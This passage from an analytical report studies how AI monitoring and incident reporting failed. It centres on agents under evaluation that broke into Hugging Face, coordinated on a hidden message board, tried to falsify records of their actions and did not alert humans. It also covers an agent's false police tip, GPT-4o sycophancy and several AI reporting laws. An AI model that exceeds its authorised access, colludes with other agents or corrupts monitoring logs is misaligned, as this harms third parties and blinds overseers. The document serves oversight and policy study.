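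A different part of the process failed at each stage. One team detected the problem when it saw the message board in May, and a second group of staff saw the board while investigating the alert of 27 June. The managers who handled the July outage still did not know the board existed. OpenAI's employees collectively had most of the evidence they needed, but no one person had all of it.

The failure on 27 June was in the decision. Staff received the alert, traced its cause correctly and chose to let the evaluation run. The published accounts don't include their reasons. Staff may have thought the agents were only doing what the hacking test required. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who has the authority to stop an evaluation, so staff may also have been unsure whether they could.

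In July the staff did act. They removed the access that the agents had gained and rebuilt the damaged service, which also erased the message board. But they did not deal with the agents' tendency to look for a way around any obstacle, and the agents soon found new workarounds. OpenAI took a similarly narrow view of the break-in itself at first. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company initially understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using forbidden strategies to solve hard tasks.

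The 19 July alert led to action the same day, but the agents had first entered Hugging Face's servers eight days earlier. Staff had more reason to take this alert seriously than the one in June, because Hugging Face had announced a break-in three days before it.

Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would certainly have delayed the break-in, which began two weeks later. But OpenAI tried a pause and a quick repair in early July, and the agents got out again, which suggests that the same response in June would not have been enough. To prevent the harm, staff would probably have had to keep the evaluation off until they understood why the agents were behaving this way, and that investigation took weeks once it began.

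### How much better monitoring would have helped

OpenAI already used software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations. As a result, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for days without anyone at OpenAI noticing. OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

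That estimate may be too favourable. The company used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, and a monitor usually does well on the case its designers studied. A day's notice is also much less than the two weeks and six weeks the earlier signals gave. A page on 10 July would have changed nothing if staff had treated it as they treated the alert on 27 June.

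Preventive controls might have done more than the alerts did. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. These measures change the model's behaviour before there is anything to report, so they do not depend on an engineer reading an alert correctly.

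Monitoring may also become less trustworthy as agents improve. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that investigated the incident, found that agents had repeatedly tried to replace records of their actions with false ones, though most attempts failed. About 1,200 agents used the message board and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Forlini. Some others refused to take part, but none told a human. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered telling a human.

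### Warnings from staff and limits on the outside inquiry

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to warn that the company was not doing enough to secure and monitor its tests. Executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* investigation carried by *The Straits Times*. OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

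If the account is accurate, more evidence of the kind the employees offered might not have helped, because the executives already knew about the concern and put the schedule first. Karnataka's officials similarly put keeping their doctors ahead of enforcing attendance. However, large companies receive many internal warnings, and reporters look for the ones that came true.

Nolan (2026) describes an earlier incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the swarm for weeks. An outside security team that had heard about the wiki might have been readier for what happened at Hugging Face. Detection could have helped here through publicity alone, if the people who knew had released the information.

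OpenAI concludes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it says "should" instead of "could", which is a bigger admission because it implies that staff had enough evidence to act on at the time.

No outsider has checked that judgement. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and they concentrated on why the agents behaved as they did. The sighting in May, the decision of 27 June and the response of 19 July fall outside those dates, and the investigation did not cover the company's safeguards or its handling of the alerts. Platformer reports that three researchers did the work over six days. They used one of OpenAI's models to help analyse the transcripts and could not rule out that it had misled them. In September the US senator Richard Blumenthal complained to OpenAI's chief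 executive, Sam Altman, about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures. He also asked about a wider campaign by the agents to evade monitoring (Blumenthal, 2026).

OpenAI did more than the law clearly required, and Constantin notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that caused most of the damage. But this also means that the only account of the most important decision comes from OpenAI, which made it.

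### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning during any training or testing with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. The monitors page researchers and security engineers automatically. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company has also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run. Eventually it wants severe alerts to shut systems down automatically.

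On 27 June the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, a run with a severe alert stops by default if staff are still unsure after half an hour. The agents did much of their damage over 13 hours, so a pause that early could limit the harm even if the first alert came after the break-in had begun.

False alarms could lead managers to weaken the rule. If the monitors send 20 severe alerts a month, 19 of them false, and staff can dismiss only nine of the false ones within half an hour, the other ten will each halt legitimate research. If each pause lasts six hours, the company loses 60 hours a month to false alarms. Managers with a release date to meet could then classify fewer alerts as severe, much as administrators in Udaipur allowed nurses more and more exempt days. The new rule also would not have applied on 27 June if the monitor had rated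 that alert as moderate.

Besides changing its procedures, OpenAI paused some training, moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. These costly steps show that the company had the means to respond all along but used them only after the harm had become public.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account in Canada for conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it. They also considered telling the police, but company policy was to do so only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and OpenAI concluded that the conversations did not meet that test. The user later opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attack.

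On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school before dying by suicide.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a summary of *The Guardian*'s reporting, the province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The lawsuit attributes this claim to whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*, and no court has ruled on it. OpenAI's explanation that the account fell short of its threshold could be true even if staff seriously disagreed.

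The failure occurred at the decision about how to respond to the signal. OpenAI could not search a house or take away a gun, and the police, who could do both in some circumstances, did not have OpenAI's signal. OpenAI could ban the user, and the ban protected its service from misuse, but it did nothing about the danger to people in Tumbler Ridge and did not even keep the user off ChatGPT.

### Whether a referral would have prevented the shooting

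Nobody can know whether a referral to the police would have prevented the attack. The police would have had to take the report seriously, find legal grounds to intervene, and do something that still made a difference eight months later. If the chances of these three steps were 80%, 30% and 50%, a referral would have had a 12% chance of preventing the attack (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5). If each step had a 90% chance, the figure would be 73%, and the available evidence does not rule out either estimate.

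Police had visited the home several times over concerns about the user's mental health, and had once taken guns away and later returned them to their owner. Another report might therefore have made little difference. But a report about gun violence might also have meant more to officers who knew this history than it did to reviewers at OpenAI, who presumably did not.

The chat history might help settle how clear the warning was, but British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI has refused to give it to the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). It may eventually come out through the lawsuits. Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits at the start of September, which the premier, David Eby, blamed on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge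 lawsuits*).

### The case for a high threshold

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else. They write violent fiction, describe revenge they will never take, and ask for help with thoughts that frighten them. If they expect the company to call the police, some will stop asking for help. Those it reports may face armed officers at the door during a mental health crisis, and some of these visits cause harm. OpenAI has similarly argued that unnecessary referrals can distress young people and their families.

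Whether OpenAI should refer such users to the police depends partly on how likely a referral is to prevent an attack. Suppose OpenAI bans 1,000 accounts a year for conversations as alarming as these, and one of the users goes on to kill eight people. If a referral has a 12% chance of preventing the attack, referring all 1,000 would save about one life a year on average (0.12 × 8), and the police would investigate 999 people who were never going to attack anyone. If one of those investigations led to a death, the policy would save no lives overall. If the chance were 73%, the policy would save almost six lives a year before counting any harm from the investigations, and many more people would think it worthwhile.

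OpenAI has not published the figures needed to do this calculation properly. Without them, neither the shooting nor a year without one would show whether the old threshold was right.

Requiring a threat to be imminent is harder to defend than requiring it to be credible. The imminence requirement limits referrals to the cases where the police have the least time to respond. If a danger is credible but months away, officers can make inquiries, talk to the family and involve a doctor, all without forcing entry. A privacy rule could allow for this by setting a high standard of evidence without requiring that violence be imminent.

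In late February 2026, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its referral criteria so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before it would consider a referral. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It said that under the new rules it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The looser criteria give police a chance to act on what OpenAI detects, though their effect on violence will be hard to measure because such attacks are so rare.

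A woman has sued OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the plan and had no duty to warn. It would be harder for OpenAI to claim it could not have known in the Tumbler Ridge case, where staff had read some of the conversations. But if a legal duty arises only after staff have read a conversation, companies could have a reason not to read any. A legislature that wanted more referrals would have to avoid rewarding companies for monitoring less.

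### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that the company's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number flagged allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The conversations continued, and the parents say that nobody intervened.

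If these figures are right, detection was not the main problem. A tenfold rise over four months is a signal even if the software was wrong about many individual messages, and even though a message about self-harm does not always mean immediate danger. A reviewer who saw only the weekly totals could have noticed the rise. According to the parents' account, the signal never reached a person who could act on it, so the chain broke at the fourth link or before.

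In November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed the boy more than 100 times to seek help, that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safety measures, and that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT. It argues that the complaint quotes his conversations selectively.

The two sides' figures are compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times while a separate program flags 377 messages. The recommendations were a kind of response, since they warned the person at risk and told him where to find help. That works for people who are able and willing to call. Repeating the advice is unlikely to be enough for someone who has received it dozens of times and is still in danger, so a system designed to respond to such cases would need a further step.

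It is less obvious what that step should be. Ending the conversation might leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. Calling the police raises the same concerns as in Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A trained counsellor could join the chat, but a service with hundreds of millions of users would need a great many of them.

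In September 2025, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's and receive a notification if the system detects acute distress. These alerts go to someone who has the authority, a strong motive and often the time to act. But they work only for families who have linked their accounts, and they could make matters worse for a teenager whose distress comes from home. OpenAI had also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which people in serious trouble are likely to have.

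The Raine case appears to be unresolved, so the number of flagged messages remains an allegation. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the court where the Raines sued had 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI before it on 1 December 2026. Eight state attorneys general have also sued, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare their suits to the claims that states recently settled with Meta.

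### When detection led to action

OpenAI has also acted quickly on signs of a problem. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users posted examples online over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

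Every step from warning to correction worked. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the earlier version, so it could withdraw the update from everyone at once. The evidence was public, and anybody could check it by asking the model a silly question. Few users had come to rely on the new version, so going back caused little disruption. None of these conditions held for a boy's private conversations or for a model in the middle of an evaluation that the company needed for its next release.

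Some expert testers told OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. The company released it anyway because its automated evaluations and a trial with users had gone well, and it later called this the wrong decision. It had no test for sycophancy, so the good results did not measure that problem. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement.

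The withdrawal removed the update, but the older model had similar faults. Transluce, an independent AI evaluation lab, tested several generations of chatbots on 690,853 simulated users in distress. Platformer reports that GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of its chats, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5, a competing chatbot, still reinforced delusions 36% of the time. GPT-4o explicitly endorsed suicide in 2% of cases, while the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic never did.

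The newsletter credits the improvement partly to the lawsuits over users' deaths. This is plausible because the companies had a strong financial reason to fix the problem and could do it for all their users by training a better model. If so, the harm that the monitors failed to prevent later led to learning and pressure. But the companies might have improved their models anyway, and tests with simulated users cannot measure how many deaths the change has prevented.

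Blocking monitors avoid some of the delays in these cases by acting before an output reaches anyone. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that it had trained classifiers to check users' requests and the model's answers for help with dangerous weapons. The classifiers could cut off an answer while the model was still writing it. They reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%, but also slightly increased the number of harmless requests the model refused.

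Nobody had to read an alert, decide whether it was serious or find someone with authority to act, because the developers had made those decisions when they built the system. Automatic blocking suits cases where the output itself could enable harm, such as instructions for making a weapon. It would have helped less in Tumbler Ridge, where the danger lay in what the user might do next, because withholding an answer may not stop someone who has a gun.

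### Why case reports overstate failure

These cases are not a fair sample of all alerts, because successes are less likely to become public. When a monitor catches a danger and somebody deals with it, there is usually no victim to sue, no breach to disclose and no story for a journalist. The company may also not want to reveal how close it came to an accident, or to let attackers learn how its monitoring works. Even if it did publish its success, it would have trouble proving that harm would otherwise have occurred. CISA's estimate that its ransomware warnings had saved $9 billion has the same problem.

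The size of this bias is unknown, so the same published cases are consistent with very different failure rates. Suppose the response to an alert failed in four out of five published cases. If failures are 50 times as likely as successes to be published, the true failure rate is about 7%. If they are five times as likely, it is about 44%.

Hindsight also makes the alerts that mattered look more obvious than they were, as it did in the Target breach. Judging the decision of 27 June fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had received that month and how many they had been right to dismiss. Agents often misbehave in tests without hurting anyone. According to Platformer, a recent study by Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.

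Some bias runs in the other direction, because companies can hide failures as well as successes. OpenAI did not disclose the incident at the German wiki until reporters had found it. In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Sabin. Those incidents might have stayed private if a competitor's incident had not made the news.

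These three cases also don't show that OpenAI responds worse than its competitors. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, so even very rare tragedies will involve some of them. The company has published more about the Hugging Face incident than it had to, and a company that published nothing would look better in a collection like this one.

Case reports are better at showing how a response can fail than how often it does. Comparing responses within one case can be especially useful. OpenAI's security monitors raised alerts about the same group of activities on 27 June and 19 July. Staff let the runs continue after the first alert and began stopping them after the second, so an alert alone did not determine the outcome. However, the second alert came with stronger evidence, so the comparison is not a clean experiment.

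OpenAI's new procedure could produce much better evidence. Every severe alert now starts a 30-minute clock, so the company could record the number of severe alerts, how many led to a pause, how long each pause lasted and what investigators found. If it published those totals every few months, including false alarms and harms averted, outsiders could calculate a failure rate without waiting for a lawsuit or a leak.

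## The text of AI reporting laws: compute reports and incident reports

OpenAI's managers decided whether to stop the agents that later broke into Hugging Face, and whether to tell the police about a user in Canada. Reporting laws require companies to tell officials some of what they know, and the officials may judge it differently. For this to reduce harm, companies have to report the right events, and officials have to be able to act on them.

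Some of these laws require a report on the computing power used to train a model, and others require one after an incident.

### Training compute and its thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, a common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

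The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶, so this model would exceed only the European one. If one chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 30,000 chips reach 10²⁵ operations in about ten days and 10²⁶ in about 97. California's law, SB 53, counts later training as well as the original run, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

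Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A test of the model's capabilities is better evidence of danger, but nobody can run it until the model exists. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the threshold every year from 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check this.

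### The American order of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, it required reports from companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models that learn mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to tell the federal government about the training, their protections against theft, who held the model's weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

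The order gave officials no new power to stop a training run, delay a release or demand a fix after reading a report. They could pass the information to other agencies or use it to argue for a new law.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a permanent rule for quarterly reports. Supporters of starting with monitoring could fairly argue that 15 months was too short for the reports to lead to stronger powers. But their plan depends on monitoring lasting long enough for that to happen, and a new president ended this scheme by signing another order.

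### European notification and the powers behind it

Under the AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ operations. The law then presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer can dispute this, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Developers of such models have to test them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. They do not need the Commission's approval to continue training the models or release them.

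Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers meant to be used in order. The office can first demand documents. If they are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with independent experts and access to the source code. It can then ask the developer to take specific measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, these measures include complying with the law, reducing a risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

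A developer that refuses one of these measures, which the legal text calls requests, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the same limit applies to supplying incomplete information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

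These powers suit dangers that last for months, such as a model on sale that helps people make weapons. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". That takes too long to stop agents that do much of their damage in 13 hours. Withdrawal and recall apply to models on the market, so they would do little about an unreleased model that is dangerous during testing.

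Staffing is another limit. The Next Web reported that the unit had 36 people when its powers began. Fortune (2026) reported at about the same time that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if the 38 were in addition to the 36, the total of 74 would be less than half the 160 that a report by the group Pour Demain recommends by 2030, according to Christoph.

### Chip licences that officials can refuse

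Under American export controls, a company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, before it can sell advanced AI chips to China, and BIS can refuse. The chips stay where they are unless BIS grants the licence, so an overworked office delays the trade rather than letting it through unexamined. Training, by contrast, continues even if nobody responds to the developer's compute report.

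In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July, Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant the licences. The power to refuse licences had an immediate effect, but only for as long as officials were willing to use it.

Chinese companies could also rent chips over the internet from data centres in other countries, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects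 the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all remote access to chips abroad.

BIS has few people to find companies that never apply. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reported that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. It estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. The remote-access rule may be even harder to enforce, because an inspector can count the chips in a data centre but can't tell from the machines who is renting them.

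Chip licensing also differs in purpose from the reporting laws, since it controls who gets the hardware rather than how safely they use it. OpenAI needed no export licence to run its own models on computers in its own country, so even the strictest chip controls would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Why compute may miss the danger

How dangerous a model is depends on its instructions and software as well as its abilities. OpenAI's models were far less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software, although their training compute was the same.

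Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that compute thresholds cannot account for AI agents. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it has. One of their examples is a June 2026 University of Toronto experiment showing that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Even if a criminal gives a small model the means to spread, nobody has to report it to the authorities.

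Better training methods also make a fixed threshold less useful. Suppose that each year they halve the compute needed to reach a given ability. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, below the American thresholds, and about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, below the European one. By then the public may have better defences against a model of that ability, but a law based only on compute would exempt the model whether or not those defences existed.

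Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, warning that a focus on the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He later signed SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold.

A compute threshold can still be useful for deciding which companies have to report. The criteria Matias and Zhang prefer depend partly on what customers do with a model, which its developer may not know when training begins. In the Hugging Face case, the dispute was about whether the event counted as an incident. Compute seems not to have been the obstacle, since OpenAI is one of the large developers these laws were written for.

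### Which incidents companies must report

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, an AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

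The definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code gives its signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first three are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the fourth kind requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases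 catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

If criminals copy a model's weights, SB 53's category for stolen weights doesn't require the developer to report the theft until somebody is hurt. Officials could have warned likely targets before then. The law's separate protections for whistleblowers also cover thefts that damage property, so the drafters had a wider definition available and didn't use it for companies' reports.

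New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI. It copies California's definition but shortens the normal reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The text published by the New York State Senate also requires large developers to pay for the office that will enforce the law, which should help with staffing. These developers must file a statement naming their owners and contacts before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement is closer to a licence than anything in California's law, but it doesn't depend on whether the model is safe.

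| Rule | What officials receive | Deadline | Recipient | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023–2025) | Details of training runs above 10²⁶ operations | Ongoing | Federal government | No new power to stop or change a model |
| EU AI Act, compute | Notice of models above 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks | European Commission | Demand information, evaluate the model, request changes or withdrawal, impose fines |
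| US chip export controls | Licence applications | Before export | BIS | Refuse the licence |
| EU AI Act, incidents with general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | AI Office | The same powers as for compute |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services | Review reports, pass them to other public bodies, publish yearly totals |
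| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California |

The 24-hour reports go to the authority suited to the danger, such as the police, who may be able to act immediately. For other incidents, neither state's office can order a developer to stop a test, withdraw a model or fix a fault. California's legislature wrote that reports help the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". New York's version of that sentence, which has only "monitor effectively", describes both laws more accurately.

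The attorney general of either state can sue a large developer that fails to report. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of that revenue, whereas the European maximum is 3%. Smaller frontier developers, with revenue of $500 million or less, have to report incidents but do not face these fines if they don't.

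Both laws contain one indirect way to influence how a company responds. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they handle critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework. A company could therefore be fined if it promised to halt a test after a severe alert and then let the test run. But companies write these promises themselves, and possible fines give them a reason to keep the wording vague.

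SB 53 also requires some internal warnings to reach company leaders. Large developers must let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously, send monthly updates to those who do, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every three months. This helps when lower-level managers would have withheld a warning. It would help less in a case like OpenAI's, where senior executives reportedly already knew about the employees' concerns.

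### The Hugging Face incident as a test

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, a type of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. But they did not kill or injure anyone, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

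It is less clear whether the category for deceptive models applies. The agents tried to falsify records of their actions, which looks like an attempt to undermine monitoring. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, so the exclusion is narrower than KQED reports. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the attempt, but only if it demonstrated a material increase in the risk of a catastrophe. That standard is hard to apply because there is no agreement on how likely such a catastrophe was to begin with.

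Even with a lower threshold, a report on the break-in itself would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigators connected its agents to the break-in on 20 and 21 July, a week after it ended, so New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 24 July and California's 15-day deadline one by 5 August. If the laws had covered near misses, the deadline might have run from the alert of 27 June. A 72-hour rule would then have produced a report by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began. Under a 15-day rule, the report could have arrived on 12 July, when the agents were already inside.

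Even the report of 30 June would have reached an office with no power to stop the test. Officials could have called OpenAI with questions, which might have made its managers reconsider. They could also have passed the report to another public body. The texts do not require the office to warn a private company that might be in danger, and the companies' ordinary duty to report does not require such a warning either.

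State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI was not running its best monitors on these tests. The shutdown requirement would probably have made less difference, because OpenAI's staff could already stop the runs in June and decided not to.

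California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation into the attack, which shows that a state can respond without a report under SB 53. But the public already knew about the attack because OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed it. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state had no good way to tell whether reports were absent because nothing reportable had happened or because companies had kept quiet.

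In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, although lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the attack arguably caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

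There is also a dispute about which models the law covers. The reporting duty begins when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. But OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol separately from that model, so the Commission could argue that at least one of the models involved was on the market. If the duty doesn't cover unreleased models, developers' obligation to report is weakest while they are still finding out what a model can do.

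The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their agents' attacks insufficient and used its new powers to send both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. SB 53 gave California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power to demand a fuller account.

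After receiving a report, the Commission can evaluate the models with independent experts, but the law does not require it to investigate or to bring in outsiders. The same applies to a later report from OpenAI about the German wiki that its agents took over. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the Commission, said that reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. His comment suggests that officials are looking at the planned fixes, although receiving a report doesn't require them to act.

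### The 84-day delay in Australia

One of OpenAI's agents also broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government said OpenAI did not tell it until 84 days after the breach. *MIT Technology Review* reported the figure on 30 September 2026, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026).

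Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. If both accounts are right, about 54 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI discovered the breach, and it spent the other 30 on its own investigation. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the total from 84 days to about 57, and only better detection could have removed the rest. OpenAI has apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner.

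Anthropic had a similar delay, and again most of it came before anyone at the company knew about the incident. One of its models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected the message in late September and told the police in early October.

Prompt notice could have helped in both cases because the recipients could act on it. Australian officials could close the hole in their website and check what the agent had taken, and the police could stop following a false lead. A company that has been attacked is often better placed than a regulator to limit the damage. But California and New York direct reports to public officials, and their general reporting rules do not require anyone to tell the victim.

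### Federal requests for disclosure in autumn 2026

Fischer and Presta find that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent escapes its limits. In October 2026 the White House tried to require incident reports without such a law. Anthropic had disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

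*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes guidance published soon afterwards by three federal agencies (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA). The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and compromises the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

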